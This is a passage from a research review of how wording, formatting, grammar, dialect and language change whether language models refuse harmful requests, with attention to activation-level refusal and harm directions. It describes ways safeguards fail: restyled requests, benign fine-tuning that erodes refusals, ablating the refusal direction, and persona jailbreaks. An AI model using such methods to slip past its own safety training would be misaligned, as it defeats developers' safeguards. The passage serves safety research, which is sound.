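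A request such as "create a list of healthy snacks" has a formatting phrase ("create a list of") and a subject ("healthy snacks"). In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether the formatting phrase affects refusal. They took harmful requests from seven public test sets, including SORRY-Bench and XSTest, and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its subject, using only words already in the request. This gave 2,134 pairs. They gave both versions to 36 chat models from seven families and used GPT-4o to judge the responses.

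Of the 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the shortened one. The gap was largest in Mistral's models and small or negative in the Gemma and Llama families. The gap had no significant relation to a model's size or release date, and two other judges gave similar results.

But the shortening removed more than formatting. In the examples that Xiao and colleagues print, some questions become bare commands, and some requests lose details along with the phrase. Klerings and colleagues found that models tend to refuse commands more than questions, so grammar may again explain part of the gap. A fragment like "healthy snacks" also doesn't ask for anything in particular, and a model that replies with a general remark hasn't complied.

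A smaller experiment avoids these problems by adding phrases instead of removing them. Xiao and colleagues hand-picked 50 harmful requests and added a phrase asking for the answer in one of six styles. Average compliance across the 36 models rose for all six styles. The increase was 1.5 percentage points for lists and 28.7 for Shakespearean English.

These phrases differ from registers and dialects because they change the kind of answer requested, while slang or AAE changes only the wording of the request. The results are therefore relevant to dialect only if models learn cues from a user's variety of English the way they learn them from formatting.

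### Attention and the tuning data

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each token. For each request, they subtracted the average weight on the subject from the average weight on the formatting phrase. Models that gave relatively more weight to the phrase tended to have larger compliance gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.456 across the 35 models whose weights they could read.

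That correlation is modest, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in rank. The 35 models come from only six families, and the families differ on both measures (Mistral is high on each and Gemma low), so there are far fewer than 35 independent data points. The correlation disappeared on two of the seven test sets. On XSTest, one of the two, this may be because the models answered only about 3% of the harmful requests, which left little room for a gap. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention weights explain behaviour at all.

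The evidence is more direct for the OLMo models, whose instruction data are public. Word pairs from formatting phrases that raised compliance appeared more often in those data than word pairs from phrases that didn't. This suggests that familiar phrases are the ones that weaken refusal. But the count covered all the tuning examples, so it doesn't show how many examples with a given phrase ended in a refusal.

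### Tuning a model on lists and poems

To test for a causal effect, Xiao and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had refusal training, on 1,000 harmless examples with requests from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions that an OpenAI model had generated. They wrote each request in six versions: the original, one without its formatting phrase, and four that asked for a list or a poem at the start or the end. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that mentioned safety, so the tuning data contained no refusals. They trained a separate model on each version and tested every model on the 2,134 harmful requests, reworded in the same six ways.

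Compliance with harmful requests rose after every kind of tuning, most sharply when the requests had the same style as the tuning data. For example, a model tuned on poems became especially likely to answer harmful requests for poems. The difference was already clear after about three of the roughly 16 weight updates (two passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 128). Tuning on lists caused the largest rise overall, including in other styles, and tuning on the varied original requests caused the smallest. It hardly mattered whether the style phrase came at the start or the end.

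The model had learned a cue broader than specific wording. After list tuning, it answered many more harmful requests for lists, even when they were worded differently from the tuning data. The rise was considerably smaller for harmful requests that shared only an opening word with the tuning data and didn't ask for the same kind of answer. A cue this general could presumably also form around informal English as a whole, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test that.

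In a larger run, they tuned three models on 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, on requests in the same style as the tuning examples. For comparison, its second column shows the effect of adding the phrase to the 50 hand-picked requests without tuning.

| Style | Phrase added, no tuning (mean of 36 models) | Llama-3.1-8B after tuning | Qwen2.5-3B after tuning | Gemma-3-12B after tuning |
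|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +1.5 | +28.0 | +26.9 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +10.2 | +39.4 | +29.1 | +28.2 |
| News story | +13.4 | +34.2 | +39.7 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +5.1 | +56.7 | +70.5 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 | +13.2 | −6.0 | +16.0 |
| Computer code | +3.5 | +36.0 | +11.4 | +2.9 |

Not all of these rises come from a style cue. After tuning on legal documents, Llama's compliance with the harmful requests in their original wording also rose by 52 points, so it had mostly stopped refusing in general. Tuning on news stories raised compliance by 34 points on news-style requests but by less than one point on the originals, which is much better evidence that the model had learned a cue. Qwen's compliance with requests for Shakespearean English fell slightly, but it had answered more than half of those before any tuning, so its compliance had less room to rise.

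### Harmless data that resemble harmful data

Earlier research had linked lists to lost refusals. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused essentially all of their 520 harmful test requests. After they tuned it on 100 random harmless examples from Alpaca, it complied with 13% of those requests. When they instead chose the 100 harmless examples whose internal representations were closest to those of harmful requests with harmful answers, it complied with 71%. Tuning on 100 openly harmful examples led it to comply with 66%.

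All of the closest matches were lists, so He and colleagues took 100 random examples and rewrote only the answers, as numbered or bulleted lists. Compliance after tuning rose from 13% to 55.5%. The requests were unchanged, so their style can't have been the cue. The researchers suggest that a model that has just practised opening with "1." may open its reply to a harmful request the same way, skipping the apology that usually begins a refusal. This could also explain part of Xiao and colleagues' list result, since their list requests came with list answers.

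Similarity to harmful data is at best a rough guide to which harmless examples weaken refusal. Few harmful requests look like arithmetic, yet tuning on 100 calculation and unit-conversion examples raised compliance with harmful requests to 56%. In a set of school mathematics problems, the 100 examples with the least internal similarity to harmful ones led to more compliance (47%) than the 100 with the most (18%).

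Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, varied the safety data instead. They trained Llama-2 base models on ordinary chats plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be similar or dissimilar to the harmless data used for later tuning. After that tuning, the models trained on dissimilar safety data usually complied with harmful requests less, by up to 10.33 points.

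The headline gap of 10.33 points should be discounted somewhat. It appears, for example, in the 13-billion-weight model after tuning on chat summaries, where compliance was 80.3% with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. But the models with similar safety data were already about six points worse on average before that tuning. When the later tuning used Alpaca without any added defence, dissimilar safety data did best in all four comparisons, but randomly chosen data did worse than similar data in three of them, which similarity alone doesn't predict. The similarity score also uses the model's internal state at the end of the answer, so it mixes subject, request style and answer style.

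### Does familiar or unfamiliar wording weaken refusal?

Klerings and colleagues attribute the grammar gap to unfamiliar wording, because post-training data consist mostly of commands. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute compliance to familiar wording, because the model has seen so many harmless lists that it also answers harmful requests for lists. These explanations can't both be right as general claims about how the frequency of a wording affects compliance.

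One way to reconcile them is to look at how often a wording comes with a refusal instead of how often it occurs. This is our inference, and neither group proposes it. For wording $w$, let $R_w$ be the number of post-training examples with that wording that end in a refusal, and $A_w$ the number that end in an answer. The refusal share is

$$\rho_w = \frac{R_w}{R_w + A_w}$$

Suppose a model treats harm and wording as independent pieces of evidence. Its odds of refusing a harmful request are then

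$$\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{answer})} = k \cdot \frac{\rho_w}{1 - \rho_w}$$

where $k$ is the strength of the evidence of harm. If a model could judge harm perfectly, $k$ would be enormous and wording would hardly matter. The table uses invented counts and $k = 400$.

| Wording | Examples | Refusals among them | Refusal share | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 95% |
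| Request for a list | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 67% |
| Slang | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 29% |
| Rare formal wording | 40 | 2 | 5% | 95% |

The rare wording is as safe as the plain command, although the plain command is 250 times as common. Lists and slang lower refusal because they appear almost entirely with answers in the training data.

Several results fit this reading better than the idea that a form's frequency alone strengthens or weakens refusal. Commands are the most common form in the open corpora and also the form that models refuse most reliably, so familiarity alone can't weaken refusal. Lists are presumably far more common in instruction data than Shakespearean English, yet in the 50-request experiment adding a list phrase had the smallest effect and Shakespearean English the largest. The refusal share could explain this if safety data include many harmful requests for lists and almost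 none for Shakespearean English, though nobody seems to have counted. Tuning on harmless lists lowers the refusal share for lists, and compliance with harmful requests for lists rises. When Klerings and colleagues spread the refusals in a training set across eight grammatical forms, compliance with harmful commands went up.

Other results count against this reading. Xiao and colleagues found that replacing some of the list examples with unformatted harmless ones reduced the rise in compliance with harmful list requests. They added no refusals, so the refusal share among the new list examples stayed at zero. The reading could still hold if it also counts refusals from the model's original post-training, because fewer new lists would dilute those less. But 1,000 new examples are a tiny addition to the original data, so the model would have to weight recent examples much more heavily than old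 ones. That is plausible, but it makes the reading harder to test.

Klerings and colleagues trained a model from the Llama-3.1-8B base on instruction data with no safety examples. Over ten attempts per request, it gave harmful answers to 38% of requests phrased as commands and 90% of those phrased as conditionals. Apart from any refusals that may have been left in the ordinary data, the refusal share was zero for every form, so it can't explain the 52-point gap. Some of the grammar effect must come from pretraining or from how models learn to follow instructions.

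The corpus counts for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 also conflict with this reading, since safety prompts make up a larger share of the questions than of the commands, yet models refuse harmful commands more reliably. One could narrow the reading to the share of refusals among requests that already look dangerous, though nobody has counted that share by wording. But the list and poem tuning sets were harmless and still changed how the model responded to harmful requests, so the narrower version can't explain the tuning results by itself.

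The refusal share seems to be a good explanation for what happens when a developer adds a lot of harmless data in one style, but a poor one for the gap between commands and other sentence forms.

### Predictions for slang and dialect

Slang probably has a low refusal share, because chat logs in instruction data contain plenty of informal messages with helpful answers, while most safety data are in standard English. On this reading, models should answer more harmful requests in slang and also refuse fewer near-harmful ones, which would be a threshold shift. GPT-5.5's nine-point rise in harmful compliance on slang fits the first prediction. The 11-point fall in one of Mistral's models doesn't, unless its safety data contained a lot of slang, which outsiders can't check. The tuning experiments don't test the second prediction, because Xiao and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

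The prediction is less definite for a dialect such as AAE. If AAE is nearly absent from both the instruction data and the safety data, only a handful of examples determine its refusal share. The model would then presumably treat AAE like the style it represents most similarly. If that is standard English, the gap should be small, and if it is casual chat, AAE should get the same extra compliance as slang.

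The more worrying prediction is that a developer who tries to make a model serve AAE speakers better might cause it to answer harmful requests in AAE that it used to refuse. If the developer added thousands of ordinary AAE conversations to the instruction data without AAE refusals alongside them, refusals would fall towards zero as a share of the AAE data. A company that tunes a model on its own customers' messages could cause the same problem without intending to.

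A fairly small experiment could refute the idea that the share of refusals among a style's training examples explains compliance in that style. Researchers could tune copies of one model on sets containing either 100 or 1,000 examples in a single style, 5% of them refusals, and fill the rest of each set with the same unstyled data. If compliance in that style depends on the number of examples, frequency matters and the refusal share is at most a partial explanation. They could then keep the number at 1,000 and vary the share of refusals. SafeStyle, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, comes close to this second test because it adds a few refusals in the tuning style and hardly changes how common the style is.

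Testing this for dialect would require harmless conversations by AAE speakers and standard English versions of them. Researchers would tune one copy of a model on each set, then give both copies the same harmful and near-harmful requests in both dialects. If harmless data in a dialect turn it into a cue to comply, the copy tuned on AAE should answer more of both kinds of request in AAE than the other copy does. If the two copies behave alike, the data don't have that effect.

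## Harm recognition and the refusal signal inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request in an unusual wording may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. Refusal counts are the same in both cases, but the first model needs to learn what the wording means, while the second needs to learn to refuse requests it already represents as harmful. To tell the cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. Harm recognition means that the activations contain the information that a request is harmful, whether or not the model refuses it.

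### The refusal direction

At each layer, the network holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, which one can picture as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these points for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded them at the markers that chat software places after the user's message, just before the model begins its reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

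$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(q)$$

Here $x(q)$ is the activation for request $q$ at one layer and one marker. Each combination of layer and marker gives its own candidate, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that changed refusal most while disturbing the model's other behaviour least. Scaled to length 1, that vector is the refusal direction, $\hat r$. The projection of an activation onto it measures the strength of the refusal signal, and subtracting the projection removes the signal:

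$$s(x) = \hat r \cdot x, \qquad x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The projection also describes a style gap in terms of the model's activations. If a new wording moves an activation by $\delta$, it changes the refusal signal by $\hat r \cdot \delta$. An equal change for harmful and near-harmful requests is a threshold shift, and a larger drop for the harmful ones is a loss of sensitivity.

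The "refusal direction" is named for what the vector does, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the difference between the averages includes anything else that distinguishes those collections.

Later work disputes that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they point different ways. But steering along any of them gives the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so one direction is still a fair summary of how readily a model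 refuses.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the refusal direction mostly doesn't represent harm. They compared the activation at the last token of the user's message with the activation at the last of the markers that follow it. Without those markers, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

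To find out what each position encodes, they looked at requests where harm and refusal disagree. A harmful request that the model answered should lie near the refused harmful requests if activations sort requests by harm, and near the answered harmless ones if they sort by response. The score for each request was

$$\cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

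where each $\mu$ is a group's average activation. At the last token of the message, answered harmful requests lay on average nearer the harmful group, and refused harmless requests lay nearer the harmless group. At the last marker the pattern reversed. The model apparently encodes harm as it finishes reading the message and its decision a few tokens later.

Subtracting averages at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. Its cosine with the refusal direction averages about 0.1 in Llama-2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Random directions in Llama-2's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero, so the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly unrelated, but probably not entirely.

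The best evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects comes from a test that reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request moved the answer towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although either direction can make the same models refuse when there is no added question.

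The evidence that models recognise harm in requests they answer is weaker for individual requests. Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a classifier and ran it on harmful SORRY-Bench requests that each model had answered. It labelled 94% of them as harmful in Llama-2, 59% in Llama-3 and 55% in Qwen2. Random guessing would have labelled half of them as harmful, so the score did little better than chance on these requests in Llama-3 and Qwen2. Some SORRY-Bench requests are mild, though, so a model that represents them as harmless isn't necessarily mistaken.

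Replication has been mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also finds harm and refusal almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.16, but its account of refusal as a response to harm holds in only two of four models. In a third, refusal follows broad moral content instead, and the fourth is unclear. Steering a Llama model along the harm direction seemed to flip 23% of its judgments, but it flipped none when the experiment was repeated with a random direction of equal strength as a control. The equivalent result for a Qwen model, 33%, still stands.

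### A harm probe across eight grammatical forms

Klerings and colleagues applied a similar method to their eight versions of each request. Their probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, compares each request with the average harmful and the average near-harmful activation, as in the score above. They averaged the activations over all tokens and the scores over all layers. They built the probe from 70% of the commands and tested it on the remaining requests in all eight versions.

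Accuracy was about 70% for every form, including those in which the models answered far more harmful requests. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm and that something else must cause the missed refusals.

A probe that is right 70% of the time can't support that much. Guessing would give 50%, so the activations do contain some information about harm, and that information remains when the grammar changes. But the probe misses much of the information the models use to refuse, since their own refusals separate harmful from near-harmful commands more accurately. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 99% of the harmful commands and 35% of the near-harmful ones, which makes its refusals 82% accurate as a classifier. The same calculation gives 87% for Apertus-8B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B.

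An accuracy of 70% with balanced errors corresponds to a separation measure $d'$ of about 1.0. Gemma-2 2B's refusals had a $d'$ of 3.2 for commands and 2.1 for conditionals. If its harm recognition had fallen by that much, and the probe read the same information with a lot of added noise, we calculate that the probe's accuracy would drop only from 70% to about 63%. A test set has 60 requests, so the standard error is six points and a drop of that size could easily go unnoticed. Averaging over several train-test splits helps, but not enough to safely describe harm recognition as intact.

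The probe might also be detecting alarming vocabulary. Llama-3.3-70B kept most of the content words when it changed the grammar, so a classifier that only counted words might do equally well on all eight forms. The model also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can detect.

A more direct test would apply the probe to the harmful conditionals that a model answered. If the probe labels nearly all of them harmful, the model represented the harm internally and answered anyway. An overall accuracy figure mixes these requests with the ones the model refused.

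Klerings and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to scramble its own activations when they represent something harmful. Harmful commands reliably triggered the scrambling, but harmful requests in other grammatical forms mostly drew ordinary refusals. This suggests that the model does not represent harm uniformly, and the group takes it as a hint that the model processes different grammatical forms along different internal routes.

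The evidence that harm recognition stays intact is stronger for some other changes of format. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares requests in conversation with requests that involve calls to software tools, and refusal differs between the two settings. A harm direction from one setting still ranks a harmful request above a harmless one in the other 73 to 94% of the time.

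### Searching for the features behind refusal

Klerings and colleagues then looked for what else feeds the refusal signal, using Gemma-2 2B. A single activation mixes many concepts, so its individual numbers mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

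Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of the activation $x$. The list $f$ has many more entries than $x$, but training penalises non-zero entries, so only a few are active for any text. Each entry is a feature with its own direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A language model writes a short label for each feature, but the labels are only rough guides.

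The search had four steps.

1. They took harmful conditionals that Gemma-2 2B had answered. These lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing, where a small change in the activations has a clear effect.
2. For layers 1 to 5, they calculated the gradient of the refusal signal $s$, which shows how a small change in each activation would alter the signal further on. The product $d_i \cdot \nabla s$ estimates how much strengthening feature $i$ would increase refusal.
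3. They discarded features that were equally active in commands and conditionals, using separate collections of sentences so that the requests' subject matter couldn't affect the choice.
4. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features in each layer that were more active in commands, read the labels and picked the ones that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing.

In the last step of the search, Klerings and colleagues chose features because their labels mentioned form, so the experiments can show that these features affect refusal but not that they matter more than the features left out.

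### Steering the "imperative" feature

Their main example is a layer 5 feature labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". They steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation at every token of the request.

| Requests steered | Change to the feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 97 harmful non-commands the model had answered | Strengthened | 100% became refusals |
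| 592 near-harmful non-commands it had answered | Strengthened | 49 to 66% became refusals, depending on the form |
| 100 harmful commands it had refused | Suppressed | 23% became answers, 8% harmful ones |
| 25 near-harmful commands it had refused | Suppressed | 36% became answers |

As a control, they added three randomly chosen features with the same multipliers. These turned an average of 18% of the answered harmful requests into refusals. Some requests are evidently so close to the boundary that almost any disturbance makes the model refuse, but the difference between 18% and 100% is far too large for this to explain.

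The control still favors the chosen feature, because the random features were tested with the multiplier that raised the refusal signal most for the chosen one. The failed Llama result shows why the strength of a control matters.

The multiplier was also large, at 1.5 times the highest activation recorded for the feature, and it was applied to every token. In real commands, the feature is presumably strong at the verb and weak elsewhere. Across the seven non-command forms, the model originally refused 15% of the near-harmful requests. With the feature strengthened, it would refuse about 62%, assuming the earlier refusals remained. It refused only 25% when the requests were in their original command form, so the steering did much more than make a question look like a command.

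Most of its effect resembles a threshold shift. For passive questions, refusals of harmful requests rose from 90 to 100 out of 100, and refusals of near-harmful ones rose from 8 to 59. We calculate that $d'$ went from 2.6 to 2.4 while the criterion fell from 0.06 to −1.4. The second $d'$ is uncertain because the model refused all 100 harmful requests, but we see no sign that it became better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

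The feature's label may also be misleading. Klerings and colleagues list nine features that affect refusal. One is labeled "phrases or questions starting with 'how to'", which isn't a command form, and strengthening it made the model refuse 91% of the harmful requests it had answered. The features they report for the other two models are one labeled "instructions" in Qwen-2.5 7B and one concerning "getting guidance or instructions" in Llama-3.1 8B. Strengthening these produced refusals for 97% and 98% of answered harmful requests. These features may all represent the user asking for instructions, which is partly a matter of content. A hypothetical question is a less plain request for instructions than a command, and a model could reasonably treat it as somewhat less dangerous.

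### Does refusal need a command as well as harm?

Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate", in which the model refuses when a request is both harmful and phrased as a command. The small classifier described earlier used the same joint condition, and their work provides some evidence for it inside a real network. Strengthening the command feature makes the model refuse every harmful request but only about half of the near-harmful ones, and models almost never refuse everyday commands.

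The same results would occur if the effects of harm and command form on the refusal signal simply added together and the model refused above a cut-off. Harmful requests that the model had answered would start just below the cut-off, near-harmful ones further down, and everyday ones far below. Raising all of them by the same amount would then push every harmful request, about half of the near-harmful ones and none of the everyday ones over the cut-off.

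Measuring the refusal signal before and after steering could separate the two accounts. Under a sum, steering should raise the signal equally for harmful and harmless requests, whereas under a joint condition it should raise the signal more for harmful ones. Strengthening the feature on everyday requests would also help, since the published control used everyday commands without steering. Under a sum, strengthening the feature enough should eventually make the model refuse even a request for a soup recipe.

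The group's conclusion goes further and calls syntax "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". The word "necessary" conflicts with their own counts, since Gemma-2 2B refused at least 76 of the 100 harmful requests in every form other than a command. It also still refused 77 of the 100 harmful commands when they pushed the feature strongly in the opposite direction. Command form contributes to refusal in this model, but harmful content alone is usually enough to cause it.

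### The same direction in other languages

Comparing languages is a harder test than changing the grammar. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages and looked for a refusal direction in each language. Removing the English direction made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

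The models use much the same refusal signal in every language, but they don't always activate it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which lie closer together inside the model in other languages than in English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when each group is compact and far from the other.

| Language | Llama-3.1 8B: separation | Llama-3.1 8B: harmful compliance | Gemma-2 9B: separation | Gemma-2 9B: harmful compliance |
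|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English has the best separation and the lowest compliance in both models, but in Llama the other languages don't follow the pattern of higher separation with lower compliance. German has the lowest separation but almost the same compliance as English, while Yoruba has the second-highest separation but by far the most compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests. Comparing projections onto the refusal direction across languages would be more informative.

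They also measured at the markers where the model forms its decision, and describe the analysis as "downstream" of harm recognition. Poor separation there could mean that the model didn't recognize the harm, or that it did but the recognition didn't carry through to the decision.

Two 2026 studies favour the second explanation. In one multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the harm directions for English and several Indian languages have a cosine of 0.90. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly unrelated to these directions (cosine at most 0.10) and grows much larger in later layers. The model can therefore detect harm about equally well across languages and still refuse unevenly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) concludes that safety failures in low-resource languages come from failing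 to act on harm rather than failing to represent it. It tests separately whether a harm direction can identify harmful requests in a language and whether adding or removing that direction changes refusal.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (*Who Bridges Safety?*, 2026) traced chains of neurons that are active when a model refuses, and found a small set that English shares with nine other languages. When they replaced the shared chains' activity with its average on harmless requests, Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 33% to 92%. Disabling random chains of the same size changed almost nothing. But disabling the full set of chains, which includes the shared ones, raised compliance only to 83%, so the size of these effects isn't a reliable guide to how much each chain matters.

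Miao and colleagues also argue that weak comprehension isn't the main problem, because a model can answer a general-knowledge question in a language and still comply with a harmful request in it. But answering an easy factual question is little evidence that the model understood a harmful request that depends on an uncommon word.

### Tying harm recognition to refusal

If a model represents harm but doesn't refuse, a developer could train it to link harm recognition to refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) try this in *HARC* on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. They first show that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer. In Llama, the directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the later layers, so a single cosine averaged across layers hides this variation.

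They also examined three kinds of successful jailbreak. Prompts that give the model a persona left the harm signal in place and weakened the refusal signal. Automatically reworded prompts weakened the harm signal instead, and prompts that hide the request in code weakened both. For the persona and reworded prompts, the harm signal was strong once the model was writing its reply, which was too late to prevent the reply. A model can therefore fail to represent the harm in a request and still represent the harm in its own answer.

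Their training method adds a penalty for each harmful request:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ are the cosines of the model's activations with the two directions, and $m$ is a target value. Training penalties push both cosines above $m$ for harmful requests and towards zero or below for harmless ones. The same penalties apply while the model writes its reply. Each term involves only one direction, so the model learns to connect harm with refusal only because both signals rise on the same requests.

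This training cut harmful compliance to a little over a fifth of its original level in both models, averaged over four jailbreak methods. Chua, Wu and colleagues report that over-refusal also fell. Their training included ordinary refusals too, which may account for some of the gain.

The method might not work equally well for every wording. It can connect refusal to harm only where the model represents harm, so the penalty on the request would help little with a dialect that the model misreads, though the penalty on the reply might still catch the harm. If the harmful training requests are all commands in standard English, the model could also learn to connect refusal to harm only for requests like those. The circuit-breaker result, where only harmful commands reliably set off the defence, is a reason to check for this.

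### What researchers have tested on slang and dialect

None of these experiments compares standard English with slang or a dialect of English. The closest work is *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which uses activation steering to reduce dialect bias rather than uneven refusal.

| Question | Grammatical form | Other languages | Slang or English dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm recognition survive the change? | Partly, by a probe with 70% accuracy | Yes in one multilingual model | No test found |
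| Does the refusal direction stay the same? | Not compared directly | Yes, nearly parallel across 14 languages | No test found |
| Do features of form affect refusal? | Yes, in three small models | Not tested in this way | No test found |
| Does tying harm to refusal close the gap? | No test found | No test found for *HARC* | No test found |

The language results make it likely that the refusal direction is the same in AAE or Singlish as in standard English, since a direction that carries over from English to Thai should carry over to another variety of English. They are much weaker evidence of how strongly a harmful request in dialect would activate that direction.

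The experiment would need fairly few resources. Native speakers would write AAE versions of the 100 harmful and 100 near-harmful requests that Klerings and colleagues used, and researchers would record the harm signal at the last token of the message and the refusal signal at the last marker. If the harm signal is weaker in AAE, the model has trouble recognising harm in the dialect. If only the refusal signal is weaker, the problem lies in the step from recognising harm to refusing. The harmful requests that the model refuses in standard English but answers in AAE would be the most informative, but there may be few of them, so the test would probably need several hundred requests to be reliable.

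## What happens when safety data are written in more styles

Models may refuse based on wording because their safety data cover too few wordings. Developers can test this by writing the data in more styles, and researchers have done so by varying grammar, answer style, English dialect and language. Models usually then answer fewer harmful requests in the added styles, but several experiments also introduced new errors, and in some others the researchers did not check for them.

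### Eight grammatical forms instead of one

Klerings and colleagues wanted to start from a model that had not been trained to refuse, so they used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has been pretrained but not post-trained. They tuned it on a tenth of the Tulu-3 supervised data with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. They cut the safety data from 10% of the examples to 1% because supervised tuning without a later preference stage tends to make models refuse too much.

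One model was trained without safety data, one with safety requests phrased only as commands, and one with safety requests that Llama-3.3-70B had reworded into varied grammatical forms. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at least once in ten tries.

| Form of the test request | No safety data | Commands only | Varied grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
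| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalised | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

The "commands only" column shows how far refusals learned from commands carry over to other forms. Harmful compliance fell by about four fifths for statements, by between a third and a half for the four kinds of question, and hardly at all for conditionals.

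With varied grammar, the average across the eight forms fell from 41% to 12%. On four general tests (knowledge, instruction following, common sense and mathematics), no score fell by as much as one point, and the mathematics score rose by almost three.

Retraining cut the rate for conditionals from 85% to 8%, which the group describes as a cut in the worst-case rate. But the highest rate after retraining is 23%, for plain commands, the form used in most safety tests. The model trained on command refusals had answered no plain commands.

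### Why plain commands got worse

Klerings and colleagues tentatively suggest two causes. The varied set contained fewer refusals of commands, and the ordinary examples were still mostly commands with helpful answers, so training still strongly favored following commands.

Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. Of every 10,000 training examples, 100 were safety data. If the eight forms had equal shares (an assumption), only 12 or 13 of those were commands, compared with about 7,200 ordinary commands. The four question forms together had 50 safety examples and about 2,700 ordinary questions, so safety examples made up roughly ten times as large a share of questions as of commands. If the refusal-share reading of style cues is right, commands should be the weakest form, which matches the results.

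The arithmetic doesn't explain why the refusals in the other seven forms, nearly 90% of the total, had so little effect on compliance with commands, which fell from 38% to 23% at best. Refusal seems to carry over poorly between commands and other forms in both directions.

The ten-try measure also exaggerates the rise, since 23% over ten tries would mean only about 2.6% per try if every request had the same chance of an answer. Each column comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance variation between runs, though 0 versus 23 out of 100 seems too large a gap to be chance alone.

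A developer could avoid the swap by keeping all the command refusals and adding the other forms. That would raise the share of safety data, which Klerings and colleagues had reduced to limit over-refusal. They don't report over-refusal for any of the three models, so we can't tell whether the varied data taught the model to recognise harmful conditionals or to refuse more conditionals of any kind. They present the experiment as evidence about the cause of the grammar gap and don't recommend it as a fix for finished models.

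### Matching a few refusals to the tuning style

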